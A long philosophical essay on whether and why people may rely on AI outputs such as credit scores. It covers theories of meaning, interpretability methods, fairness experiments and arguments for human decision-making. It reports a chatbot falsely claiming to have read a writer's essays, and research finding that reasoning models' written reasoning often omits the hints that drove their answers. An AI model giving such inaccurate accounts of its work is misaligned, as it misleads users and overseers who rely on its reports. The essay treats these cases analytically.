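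At Bank C, an engineer swaps the columns, so that people who defaulted are labelled "low risk" and people who repaid are labelled "high risk". Most of the outputs would be true if training anchored the words "high risk" to good payers, but false if the words still mean high risk. The guide doesn't settle which reading is correct. On either reading, loan officers who haven't heard about the swap gain no knowledge, because they will believe the wrong thing about nearly everyone, and the bank will lend to the wrong people.

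A system trained on fictional cases can still produce outputs about real credit risk. Suppose a developer who is short of data invents 10,000 applicants and labels each one. These cases differ from stories about unicorns, which Kripke thought fail to pick out any species, real or possible. People acquired the concept of high risk by dealing with real borrowers, and the developer learned it from them, so the chain can run back through the developer to real risk. The guide supports this answer, provided that loan officers can learn something from the outputs. Whether they can depends on how well the invented applicants resemble real ones, and a developer who thinks that hairdressers never pay their debts will probably build that belief into the cases.

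A system's training cases may not settle what its output means. Suppose all 400 of a lender's past defaulters speculated in bitcoin, and none of the 3,600 borrowers who repaid did. The defaulters' files are labelled "high risk", but the label "bitcoin speculator" would have sorted the files in exactly the same way. The developer's choice of words might settle the meaning, and so might the guide, because a loan officer can usually find out about bitcoin by asking and learns more if the output is about risk. If bitcoin then triples in price and the speculators all start repaying, the system will go on flagging them. Those outputs will be false if they mean "high risk", but true and of no use to the lender if they mean "bitcoin speculator".

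### Assessors' scores and actual defaults

Cappelen and Dever don't always train their credit system on the same labels. In the opening story, SmartCredit learns from the scores that human assessors gave to applicants, but in a later example a system learns from actual defaults. The two kinds of training would probably produce different numbers for many applicants, and the numbers might also differ in meaning.

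If SmartCredit was trained on assessors' scores, its output of 550 might be about what an assessor would have thought of Lucie, since that is what training rewarded the system for matching. The Kripkean answer is that the output is about creditworthiness, because the assessors were using a concept they had learned from other lenders, and the system is one more link in that chain. Similarly, a pupil who learns the word "planet" from a teacher talks about planets, not about the teacher's opinions, even if the teacher thought that the Moon was one. On this answer, SmartCredit still inherits the assessors' mistakes.

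Actual defaults tie the output more closely to the world, but to a slightly different feature. A default is an event, while high risk is a condition that a person can be in without ever defaulting. Someone with three maxed-out credit cards who then wins the lottery was a high risk but will repay. The later system's output could be about the event or the condition. The guide doesn't obviously favour either, since a bank can use both kinds of information.

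A borrower who stops paying in the second month of a mortgage may cost the bank far more than one who misses only the last two payments. Cappelen and Dever therefore distinguish default from costly default, and a developer who adjusts a system to raise profits could shift its score from predicting default towards predicting costly default without renaming it.

Any system that keeps learning can drift in this way, which is why they insist that AI systems are dynamic and can change their goals. A hospital might train a cancer detector on biopsy results, then update it every month with records of which patients had surgery. After a few years, the output may correspond more closely to surgeons' decisions than to the disease. Names can also change their meaning. The philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out that "Madagascar" once referred to part of the African mainland and came to refer to the island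 through a misunderstanding. That change has no exact date, and a hospital would find it just as hard to say when its detector's "cancer" label stopped meaning cancer.

### The property S

In the book, Cappelen and Dever use StopSignDetector to argue against Alfred. If training succeeded, the network must be responding to some property, S, that separates the training photographs with stop signs from those without. S is a structural property, some pattern in the pixel values, and may be quite unlike anything people have in mind when they think of a stop sign. Training shows that S and stop signs went together in those photographs. That might be a coincidence, and they argue that a coincidence in the training photographs is no reason to trust the network with a new one.

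They also have evidence that an image of a stop sign can lack S. Researchers can get a network to misclassify a stop sign by altering a photograph so slightly that people can hardly see a difference. A few stickers on a real sign can do the same. The image then no longer has S, although drivers still see a stop sign.

This is a good argument against treating success on training cases as a reason to trust a system. But Alfred can test the system on held-out photographs, and a good enough result would rule out coincidence for other photographs from the same source, whatever S is and whether or not the output has any content.

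This test misses the altered images because a random sample almost never includes one. Someone has to make them, deliberately choosing cases where S and stop signs don't coincide. A guarantee about the average photograph gives little protection against an opponent who chooses the photographs. Credit scores have the same weakness if applicants learn which entries raise a score and change them without becoming more likely to repay. The argument also applies when nobody intends harm but the source of the cases changes, as it did when the ring detector moved to another clinic.

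It is less clear that content would help. Even if the output means that there is a stop sign, the network still fails on the sign with the stickers, and the car still drives through the junction. Cappelen and Dever can say that the output is false in this case, whereas for Alfred it is only misleading evidence. But Alfred cares about stop signs, so he will count it as a failure too. The argument may also prove too much, because children learn what a stop sign is from a limited number of examples as well.

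Alfred has more trouble explaining what the output is evidence for. A positive output raises the probability of a stop sign, but also of a red octagon, a road junction and S itself, and it is better evidence of S than of anything else. Alfred will say that the developers labelled the photographs for stop signs and that drivers need to know about stop signs. This reply appeals to the history of the training and the interests of the users, and his opponents base their account of content on the same things. They conjecture that the two views will merge, and on this point the views have nearly merged already.

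### Contents that nobody shares

In his review of the book for *Philosophical Quarterly*, Nikhil Mahant says its essential premise is that the outputs of neural networks seem to have the same contents as the corresponding human sentences. The later paper discusses what would follow if the contents differ. Engineers who build a credit system intend its outputs to mean that a client is a low or a high risk, but Cappelen and Dever point out that the system could fail to achieve this. Even if it printed "Lucie is high risk", that would not prove that the output had the intended meaning, because the system's words might not mean what they mean in English.

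They imagine a community in which people have begun to die younger. Researchers feed a system everything from hospital records and crime reports to weather patterns, and it identifies a crucial factor in some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be a disease that no one has named. It might instead be something that matches none of the categories people have, in which case no translation of the output would be accurate.

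One remedy is to find a human content that corresponds closely enough to the alien one. People do this among themselves. "Ouch" expresses pain and doesn't describe anything, but a listener can treat it as a report of pain and little goes wrong. The other remedy is to adopt the alien content by coining a word for it, such as "gloobish". Cappelen and Dever warn that if "gloobish" just means "has whatever feature the system picks out when its red light flashes", users of the word have learned nothing about the feature. They would need to make the word mean the feature itself, as people can do with technical terms by deferring to experts. It is uncertain whether anyone can defer in that way to a machine that may know nothing.

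A bridge could hide a mistake in a bank's lending decisions. A system might sort applicants by some alien feature that coincides with high risk for 97 in every 100 of them. A bank that reads the output as "high risk" would then be wrong about the other three, although the output itself was correct about all 100. Those three would be refused a loan because of a mistranslation. Alfred would record three errors, which is all he needs to know to decide whether to use the system. To correct the mistake, though, somebody would have to find out that the system and the bank had been sorting people by different features.

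If alien contents are possible, there must be some limit on what counts as having content. In the paper, a man called Alex claims that his pet rock is saying that it's snowing. When a friend objects that the rock has no beliefs and takes part in no conventions, Alex answers that rocks get their meaning in their own way, from the position of their quartz crystals. Cappelen and Dever explain what is wrong with this by comparing content with a recession. A society without banks or money could have a recession, because its barter could slow down, but a recession couldn't consist in everybody needing a haircut. Similarly, if content is a matter of the conditions under which something would be true, then whatever gives a thing content must explain why it has those conditions and not others, and the position of quartz crystals can't explain that.

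That reply is conditional. Mścisławski considers it a weakness of the book that its authors never explain what they mean by content, and the paper only partly makes up for this. Where a system's contents might not have truth conditions, the authors instead ask what content is for, such as making actions open to rational assessment. They are fairly optimistic about systems that recognise tumours or rate borrowers. Because people built these systems to draw distinctions that people already draw, the authors call the systems fundamentally different from us, but not alien.

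### What a shared concept would justify

Even if all of this is right and 550 does mean that Lucie is a high risk, that output may be false, and she may be an excellent credit risk. The ring detector shows how unreliable an output can be even when it means what we take it to mean. If the developers took their labels from biopsies, the detector's training made its output about cancer. A copy at the other clinic had the same training, so its output is also about cancer, but it is right for only half of the images there.

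In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) call meaning "a low bar" and deny that it amounts to any kind of endorsement. They discuss a 2025 exchange in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It praised pieces that it had never retrieved. When she asked whether it was really reading them, it answered, "I am actually reading them—every word", and then attributed to her a line that she had not written. We can call that answer false only if its words have their ordinary meaning. Stone and Stojnić add that even true outputs would offer only modest protection.

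Stone and Stojnić think the social conventions and mechanical processes behind human language already cover a chatbot's sentences. They don't appeal to Kripkean anchoring in training data or attribute minds to chatbots. Cappelen and Dever, by contrast, defend the view in *Going Whole Hog* (2025) that chatbots such as ChatGPT have beliefs and desires, although in their paper on alien content they thought it plausible that AI systems have neither. Stone and Stojnić think that rethinking language and mind so thoroughly raises as many questions as it answers. Neither position would help a lender much, because English has no convention about what a credit score of 550 means, and a credit formula doesn't hold conversations from which anyone might infer beliefs.

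A lender needs to know what the output is about in order to test it. An auditor might check SmartCredit's verdicts on 1,000 past borrowers and find that they match the assessors' verdicts in 950 cases and the borrowers' later repayments in 700. The system is 95 per cent accurate if its verdicts are about what assessors would say, and 70 per cent accurate if they are about repayment. Alfred could report both figures and rightly say that a bank should care only about the second. But if the bank also tells Lucie that she is a high risk, it has made a claim about her, and the 95 per cent figure does not support that claim.

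Cappelen and Dever hold only that shared concepts would partly justify reliance on AI, and their guide doesn't show that a system is accurate. The guide favours meanings from which readers gain knowledge, and nobody gains knowledge from outputs that are mostly false, so one might infer that if an output means "high risk", the system must be fairly good at recognising high risks. The inference fails however one applies the guide. If one applies the guide to one system at a time, the bank must find out how well the outputs correlate with repayment before it can say what they mean, so it can't use the meaning as its reason for believing in the correlation. If one uses the guide to choose a general theory for all systems, it might well select anchoring by training, under which outputs keep their meaning even when they are hopelessly inaccurate. In both cases the bank needs other evidence that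 550 tracks anything about Lucie.

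## The view that we must know which features the system uses

The bank might find that evidence by checking which entries in Lucie's file affect her score. If debts and missed payments affect it, the bank has some reason to expect the score to work for next year's applicants too, but it should worry if the typeface of her payslip does, however accurate the score has been so far. Several philosophers and computer scientists think that a bank isn't entitled to rely on the score if it can't tell which kind of entry affects it. They disagree about how much the bank must know, and it is also unclear how much anyone can find out about a large neural network.

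### Evidence that links a model to the world

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that scientists can often use a model to understand something in the world without understanding how the model works. She doesn't think the model's complexity is the obstacle to such understanding.

Sullivan starts with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of coin lie on a checkerboard, and a coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70 per cent of its neighbours are of the other kind. The board ends up segregated, even though no coin moves just because it is in a minority. The model works the same way with real coins or in any programming language, so knowing those details teaches us nothing about cities. But until researchers had gathered evidence about why real people move house, the model showed only how segregation could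 arise. Sullivan calls this problem "link uncertainty", the extent to which scientists lack evidence connecting a model to what it is meant to represent.

She then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. She thinks link uncertainty is low for a 2017 system that classifies photographs of moles, because doctors already knew that a mole's appearance is a good guide to melanoma. She thinks it is very high for a network that predicted people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Given five pictures each of a gay person and a straight person, the network correctly identified which was which 91 per cent of the time for men and 83 per cent for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones shape both faces and orientation, but the network relied partly on grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, which those hormones don't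 explain.

She places "deep patient" between these. It is a network that researchers trained on the medical records of about 700,000 people to predict 78 conditions. One of them admitted, "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work". The network did surprisingly badly at predicting diabetes without complications. The researchers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test is little evidence of illness. If so, the network's success with other diseases may partly depend on doctors' earlier decisions to order tests.

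The mole example is less secure than Sullivan suggests. Dermatology shows that a network could recognise melanoma by the look of a mole, but not that this network does, and the same science supported the ring detector. Sullivan partly concedes this. She thinks that developers should use indirect checks to reject networks that respond to the background of a picture, and that we can learn very little from a model's inputs and outputs alone. So her view also requires a rough idea of which features matter.

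Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, argues that Sullivan misidentifies what scientists don't know. Schelling made up his rules, whereas a trained network gets its patterns from data about its target. According to Jensen, scientists don't know the causes behind these patterns, a gap she calls mechanism uncertainty. She classes such networks as phenomenological models, which capture regularities without explaining them, just as someone could make a tide table from old records without knowing that the moon affects the tides.

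*Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (Zerilli 2022) discusses a case that supports her. A system that predicts recovery from pneumonia may associate asthma with unusually good outcomes. The correlation is real, but it probably exists because hospitals treat asthmatics with pneumonia more aggressively. If a hospital sent asthmatics home because of their low predicted risk, it would withdraw the treatment that made their risk low. Testing the system on held-out cases would not reveal this problem, because those cases come from a time when asthmatics were still getting the treatment.

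### Right by accident

The political philosopher Seth Lazar has a different reason for wanting to know the features. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), which is about people and organisations that use AI to govern others, he argues that fair procedures should protect people both from unjustified decisions and from decisions that are justified only by accident. He compares a public that hands its decisions to an inscrutable model to a man who runs his life by his horoscope and happens to do very well. Someone who made the same choices and understood why they were good would be more in charge of his own life.

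Lazar wants to know whether a slight change to the inputs would have reversed a decision, and whether the engineer chose arbitrarily between models that perform equally well overall but treat particular people differently. Such a choice can affect many people. For example, two credit models might each be right about 900 of the same 1,000 applicants and wrong about a different 100. The models would then disagree about 200 people, and if an engineer chose between them by tossing a coin, the outcomes of those 200 applications would depend on chance.

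A reliabilist can accept most of this, since an output that is right only by luck doesn't track anything. The disagreement is about systems that are robustly right, but for reasons that seem inappropriate. Lazar thinks that people's browsing history shouldn't affect their credit. If it turned out to predict repayment very well, year after year, Alfred would use it, but nothing in Lazar's argument suggests that he would change his mind.

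Explanations can also expose a rule that nobody was entitled to apply. In Australia's "Robodebt" scandal, an automated system sent thousands of people demands to repay welfare benefits. It had averaged their incomes over time, so people with irregular work appeared to have earned money in weeks when they earned nothing. Anyone who knew about that rule could object to it without seeing any code. Lazar accordingly asks that a reasonably competent citizen be able to find out which rules and evidence went into decisions, and whether similar people got similar treatment, but he doesn't ask for a technical account of every model.

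Lazar makes an exception for medicine. He accepts London's argument there because clinical trials can establish that a treatment works and patients usually have good reason to trust their doctors, whose interests match theirs. He thinks these conditions often fail elsewhere. His case for explanation is therefore strongest where a record of accuracy is hardest to get, as in detention decisions, because no trial can reveal what a particular defendant would have done if the judge hadn't locked him up.

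### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that courts and banks shouldn't use models that need explaining. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, recommends interpretable models, whose makers restrict their form so that people can follow them. One of her examples predicts whether somebody will be arrested within two years, and fits in four lines:

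- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three past offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three past offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A program found these rules by searching through the data. They are about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial system that many American courts use and that needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of the entries, the chance that a form with 130 entries contains at least one mistake is

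1 − 0.99<sup>130</sup> ≈ 0.73

so nearly three forms in four would be wrong somewhere. A judge who reads the four lines can also see that they ignore the seriousness of the current charge, and can allow for it. COMPAS ignores it too, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that for many problems a readable model can be as accurate as an unreadable one, though many engineers assume otherwise. Many very different models often fit the same data about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the "Rashomon effect". Rudin reasons that if there are many good models, some of them will probably be simple. This is most likely when the outcome is noisy, meaning that people with identical records can turn out differently, because a complicated model then has little real pattern to find that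 a simple one would miss. She learned this while predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York. No complex method beat a simple one, and the power engineers, who could read the simple model, helped her team correct the data.

Repayment and reoffending are noisy in this way, so banks and courts would probably lose little by switching to readable models. Switching would be harder for hospitals. Rudin agrees that enormous neural networks dominate work with images and language, and nobody has a list of four rules that finds melanoma in an image. Making a model readable also doesn't fix a doubtful label, and the four lines above still predict arrests rather than crimes.

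### Reasons instead of mechanisms

John Zerilli argues that an explanation in terms of beliefs and goals is often enough to judge an automated decision, even when nobody can read the network that made it. The explanation must be short enough to grasp and must let people predict what the system will do in other cases. When a town council bans tall buildings, it explains that it wants to protect the parks and believes that towers would spoil them, and nobody asks how the councillors' brains produced the decision. Zerilli borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who pointed out that the easiest way to predict a chess computer is to treat it as if it wanted to win. If a parole system treats Hispanic heritage and a sibling's conviction for union picketing as signs of danger, a prisoner who knows this can challenge the score without seeing the system's weights.

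Rudin replies that an explanation which matches a model in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and that the person receiving it can't tell which group they are in. An explanation that matches in every case can still mislead. In American data, age and criminal record are correlated with race, so a simplified copy of a reoffending model could explain a prisoner's high score by his being black, even if the original model never received anyone's race. Zerilli accepts that such an explanation would be misleading, but considers it valuable if it predicts the scores. Which of them is right depends on what the prisoner wants to do. He needs the link between race and scores if he wants to show that the system is harder on black people, but he must know which entries the model used if he wants to correct a mistake in his file.

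Zerilli makes exceptions for explanations that don't predict the system well, and for correlations that no one can make sense of. His view therefore depends heavily on whether the available methods produce explanations that predict what the system will do.

### Fitting a simple model around one decision

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the best-known method, LIME, in *Why Should I Trust You?* To explain Lucie's 550, a program would make thousands of altered copies of her file, with a little more income in one and a missed payment fewer in another, and run them all through SmartCredit. It would then look for a simple formula that gives nearly the same scores, paying most attention to the copies that are most like the original. If f(z) is SmartCredit's score for an altered file z, g(z) is the formula's score, and w(z) is larger the closer z is to Lucie's real file, the program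 chooses a short formula g that makes

Σ w(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

as small as possible. It might find that each missed payment costs her 20 points and each extra £1,000 of income gains her 2. This holds only for people very like Lucie. For a photograph, the program blanks out different patches and finds which of them matter most to the verdict.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that they had deliberately trained badly. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, in which all the wolves stood in snow and none of the huskies did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its classifications, including a husky in snow that it labelled a wolf and a wolf without snow that it labelled a husky. Ten of the students trusted it, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw which patches of each picture LIME highlighted, only three still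 trusted it, and 25 mentioned snow.

That is an impressive change, but snow is easy to recognise, all the students had studied machine learning, and the two mistakes they were shown were already a strong hint. The experiment shows that LIME can help people notice a crude shortcut, but it doesn't show that a model is free of shortcuts when LIME reveals none.

Researchers still have no settled way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, propose a test that Zerilli should like. They add up the effects that an explanation assigns to each feature and measure how well the total reproduces the model's outputs for new cases. They compared LIME with three other methods on 13 real datasets and 9 artificial ones. One method, SHAP, divides each prediction into contributions from the features. Another, the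 partial dependence plot, shows what the average prediction would be if everyone had the same value for some feature, such as income. The plots did slightly better than SHAP where the features were independent. SHAP did best on real data, where features such as age and income are usually correlated.

Selbæk and Hammer also tested the usual quality scores by deliberately damaging some explanations. One score failed to detect that they had shuffled an explanation's parts, and two others were higher for the damaged explanations than for the intact ones. A bank that used these scores to choose its explanation method could choose a worse one.

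### Heat maps

For images, the most common explanation has long been a heat map, or saliency map, which colours the parts of a picture that most affect the output. In the simplest version, a program calculates for each pixel how much the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter, and colours the pixels with the largest effects. Such a map would probably expose the ring detector, because it would colour the ink.

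A saliency map shows which parts of an image the network responds to, but not how it uses them. Rudin prints two maps for one photograph of a dog, one meant to show the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it is a transverse flute. The two maps look nearly the same. Developers usually publish only the map for the correct answer, so their readers don't see this similarity.

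In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested the maps by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until the network had lost everything it had learned. If a map shows what the network has learned, it ought to change drastically. Some kinds of map did, including the simple one described above. But the maps from a method called guided backpropagation hardly changed, which suggests that they were mostly tracing the edges of objects, as a program could do without any training. A doctor would have found those maps convincing, since doctors look at the edge of a mole. Even a map that passes the test may not show how the network uses a region, because passing shows only that the map depends on the weights.

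### Editing the image

A heat map cannot identify a shortcut such as the overall colour of a photograph, because that colour is not confined to one part of the image. Researchers can instead edit the image and see which changes alter the network's verdict. DeGrave and colleagues, at the University of Washington and Stanford, did this for five skin-cancer classifiers in *Auditing the Inference Processes of Medical-Image Classifiers* (2023).

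Researchers trained a second network to redraw photographs of moles so that they still looked real but got a different verdict from the melanoma classifier. This produced pairs of pictures, one of which the classifier rated more like melanoma than the other. Dermatologists compared the pictures in each pair and described what had changed. Often it was the pattern of pigment in the mole, which dermatologists also use in diagnosis. But the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph had also changed, and either could differ between clinics for reasons unrelated to cancer.

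This is better evidence than a heat map, because the researchers changed the picture and saw the verdict change. They also didn't have to suspect colour balance in advance. But they did need experts to describe the differences, and a network might respond to something that no dermatologist has a name for. When several things change at once, comparing the pair doesn't show which one changed the verdict. The result is also mixed, because a classifier that uses both pigment and colour balance is neither a lesion detector nor a ring detector. The audit doesn't show how many patients it will misdiagnose at the next clinic, so the hospital still has to test it on patients.

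### Finding and altering features inside the network

Researchers can also edit the network. Each layer of a network turns its input into a long list of numbers. To find where a language model registers an applicant's sex, say, researchers run many CVs through it, average the lists for the men's CVs and for the women's, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction, d, which they scale to length 1. If h is the list for a new CV, then h·d measures how far it lies in that direction, and the researchers can replace h with

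h′ = h + (m − h·d) d

where m is a fixed value midway between men and women. Every CV now has the same value along d, whatever the applicant's sex. If the model's decisions change, something along that direction was influencing them.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used this approach on language models asked to decide which candidates to interview. When they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture, the models favoured women over men and black candidates over white ones, with interview rates differing by up to 12 per cent. Telling the models not to discriminate didn't reliably help. In the models whose internal numbers they could edit, holding the values along the directions for race and sex constant kept the gap below 2.5 per cent and left the models' other abilities largely intact.

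An experiment like this comes closer than any heat map to showing what influenced a decision. But like sorting moles by ink, it can only test a feature that somebody has already thought of. It also requires access to the model's internals, which a bank that rents a model from another company usually doesn't have.

### The reasons that language models give

Anyone can ask a language model for its reasons, and many models now write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before they answer. But these explanations are outputs too, and training may have shaped them to sound reasonable, so they may not show which features the model used. Zerilli assumed that the systems he discussed were too simple to have hidden motives, so that an accurate list of their "beliefs" would be enough to predict them. That assumption is harder to apply to models that write their own explanations.

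Karvonen and Marks found that the models' written reasoning gave no sign of the bias. The models could infer a candidate's race from a detail as slight as the name of a college, and someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the decisions fair.

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic measured how often this happens in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions, once plainly and once with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was almost certainly the cause, so the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Newer models have replaced both, and the test used exam questions rather than loan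 applications, so the percentages may not carry over. But a lender could easily run a similar test. It could change one entry in a file, see whether the decision changes, and check whether the stated reasons mention that entry. Until it has done so, it shouldn't give Lucie the model's reasons as the reasons for her refusal, particularly where the law entitles her to the real ones.

### What people want from equally accurate systems

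Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should build systems that reason as their users do and report that reasoning truthfully. They surveyed 150 people in the United States about three imaginary kinds of AI, all equally accurate. The first couldn't explain its outputs. The other two explained them accurately, but one reasoned in a way that could feel foreign to people, while the other reasoned like a thoughtful, informed person. In 5 of 16 areas, including medical allocation, bail and military targeting, a clear majority preferred the humanlike system. People were least likely to care when the task was forecasting the weather or scheduling meetings.

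The survey included more detailed questions about deciding which patient gets a donated kidney. Most respondents called accuracy essential. Over a quarter called it essential that the system decide as they would with enough time and information, and about another quarter called this very desirable. When respondents ranked several versions, a humanlike system that was easy to understand and modify came first. A humanlike system that was easy to understand but impossible to modify came second, and a system with foreign reasoning that was easy to understand and modify came third.

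The wording probably helped the humanlike system, since few people would choose a system described as "foreign" over one described as "thoughtful" and "informed". Because all the systems were equally accurate, the survey didn't measure how many failed transplants people would accept in return for reasons they recognise. London's patients face that choice, and they may well choose differently. The survey does suggest that many people want a truthful account of how the system decides as well as a good record, and that account was missing in the experiments on language models.

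In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026) argues that people must be able to explain the decision, which they can sometimes do without explaining the system. A dermatologist might let an opaque classifier pick out moles for a second look, then decide which ones to remove by examining them herself. She could then give each patient her actual reasons. This works for the moles that the classifier flags, but if she never looks again at the others, the classifier alone determines what happens to them, and she has no reasons of her own to give a patient whose melanoma it missed.

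## The view that some decisions should stay with people

Buijsman's dermatologist decides for herself which moles to remove, so that she can give her patients reasons. If an AI system supplied good reasons with its verdicts, she might seem unnecessary. Some philosophers would still object to leaving certain decisions to the system, even if it detected cancer or predicted reoffending more accurately than any doctor or judge. Their arguments concern what people in certain jobs owe to others, what it takes to make a claim, and the kind of evidence that a prediction provides.

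### What a judge owes a defendant

Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), imagines an AI system that always reaches the same conclusions as human experts. If a court used it to sentence someone to life in prison, she thinks the court would wrong the prisoner, even though a good judge would have chosen the same sentence. She argues that people are entitled to what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, simply because they are human moral agents. In a decision this serious, respect requires somebody to "bear the moral weight". A person has to endorse the sentence for this prisoner, knowing what it will do to his life. She thinks an AI system can't do this, because it lacks self-consciousness and doesn't share human vulnerability, and that an official who merely reads out the system's result doesn't do it either.

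She argues that judges and doctors have duties to particular people because of their jobs, and that they neglect those duties by outsourcing a grave decision, even if it turns out well. This differs from the complaint that nobody can be blamed when a system makes a mistake. She also thinks that judges and doctors lose something themselves when they outsource these decisions. A judge who must impose a harsh penalty on a defendant in person has to keep asking whether the law is right, and a society that automates such cases may stop questioning its laws.

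Susienka assumes that the person and the AI reach identical conclusions, which leaves out the hardest case, where the AI makes fewer mistakes. Suppose that judges would needlessly detain 100 of 1,000 defendants, and a system would needlessly detain 60. Most of the people it spared from jail would probably give up being recognised by a judge in order to go home. Susienka partly accepts this, allowing that AI may sometimes be the best option overall and that people whom the courts have treated unfairly may prefer it. She wants a right to a human decision in some cases, and would let public debate settle which.

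Her argument covers less of medicine than she suggests. Patients seldom meet the pathologist who examines their biopsy, and few feel slighted when a machine counts their blood cells. They want a doctor to tell them the result and help them decide what to do. Recognition matters a great deal in that conversation, and in a decision to refuse someone life-saving treatment, but hardly at all in determining whether cells are malignant. A court can't so easily separate what it finds from how it treats the person, because convicting someone also condemns them.

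The argument is weaker for credit because Lucie's bank doesn't owe her the duty of care that a doctor would, though a refusal may change her life. Susienka treats autonomous weapons as a separate case, partly because soldiers have no such relationship with the people they attack. But if everyone is entitled to recognition respect, so are strangers in a war, and it would be odd to require a human decision for a prison sentence but not for a killing in war.

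Susienka doubts that having a judge sign off each output would be enough. She cites a Council of Europe report by Karen Yeung, which warns that human supervisors may become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for systems they only partly control. Judges in a hurry would also seldom overrule the system. These are good objections to rubber-stamping, but they are much weaker against a judge who hears the defendant, treats the score as one piece of evidence and then makes up her own mind.

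### Who stands behind the output

*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) starts from the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that to assert something is to take responsibility for it. If you claim that a wire is pure copper, you must accept that it conducts electricity, deny that it is aluminium, and give reasons if someone challenges you. You must also be ready to act on what you claim. In Brandom's example, a two-year-old announces that the house is on fire but has no idea that this is a reason to leave, so the child has said the words without really making the claim.

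Most philosophers who have considered the question agree that machines can't be morally responsible for anything. If so, and if Brandom is right that asserting something requires taking responsibility for it, machines can't assert anything, and their outputs aren't testimony. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that an output gives nobody a reason to believe or do anything unless somebody vouches for it.

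They compare AI systems to another of Brandom's examples, a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things. They hold that AI outputs, like the squawks, have no conceptual content, which is the opposite of Cappelen and Dever's view. But Brandom allows that a listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, because the two occur together. Alfred wanted only this kind of inference from a credit score, as the miners did from their canaries. So calling an output worthless until someone vouches for it is too strong, unless noticing that it is reliable already counts as vouching.

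The argument is stronger as a demand on the people who use the system. If Lucie disputes her score and the loan officer replies that the computer produced it, he has given an excuse, not a justification. Someone at the bank must be able to explain why the score deserves trust, and must answer for it if it doesn't. Sparrow and Flenady don't require this person to understand how the machine works. It may be enough that someone with a record of sound judgment has watched it perform reliably over time. But they warn against simply appointing someone to answer for outputs he can't check, because that would hold him responsible for claims he never made.

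This demand applies to all four kinds of decision but does not rule out using AI in any of them. A hospital can meet it by comparing a cancer detector's outputs with biopsies. An army will find it much harder, because nobody can tell whether a targeting system is reliable without finding out who the dead were. Limiting the machine to listing targets does not help if soldiers routinely attack everyone on the list.

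### The gatecrashers

Cohen (1977), in *The Probable and the Provable*, imagines a rodeo with 1,000 people in the seats, of whom only 499 paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and no witness can say who climbed the fence. They sue one spectator for the price of admission. In a civil case, the side that is more likely to be right normally wins, and the probability that this spectator didn't pay is

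501 / 1,000 = 0.501

so the organisers ought to win. But then they ought to win against every other spectator too, and could collect 1,000 admission fees from a crowd in which 499 people had already paid. Cohen considers this absurdly unjust.

Raising the probability of guilt doesn't seem to make statistical evidence enough to convict someone. Holm (2023), in *Statistical evidence and algorithmic decision-making*, discusses a case in which 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard join in killing a guard, and nobody knows which one held back. Most scholars would not convict any of the prisoners on that basis, although each is 99 per cent likely to be guilty. Yet they would generally accept the word of a witness who is right 95 per cent of the time.

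*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) traces the difference to sensitivity, Nozick's condition that you would not hold a belief if it were false. If the prisoner had held back, the witness would probably not have named him. But the figures for the yard would have been almost the same, so a court relying on them would still have convicted him. The same is true of lotteries. Even if your ticket has only a one in a million chance of winning, you don't know that it has lost until you see the winning number in the newspaper, although newspapers occasionally print the wrong number.

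Cohen's figures don't quite fit this explanation. If the spectator had paid, 500 of the 1,000 people would have paid, the probability would have been exactly 0.5, and the organisers would have lost. The judgment against him is therefore sensitive, though only because the numbers are so close, and it still seems unjust. Blome-Tillmann gives a stronger counterexample in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law*. Sarah is walking to the pub to watch a match when she sees people climbing into the stadium, and she joins them. Seventy per cent of the crowd are gatecrashers, and a camera has photographed her inside. If she hadn't gatecrashed, she would have been in the pub and nobody would have sued her, so a judgment against her is sensitive. But the court has no better evidence against her than against anyone else in the crowd. Enoch and Spectre reply in *Sensitivity,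 Safety, and the Law* that they meant to explain only the central cases, and that single exceptions don't refute such a claim, just as they don't refute the claim that smoking causes cancer.

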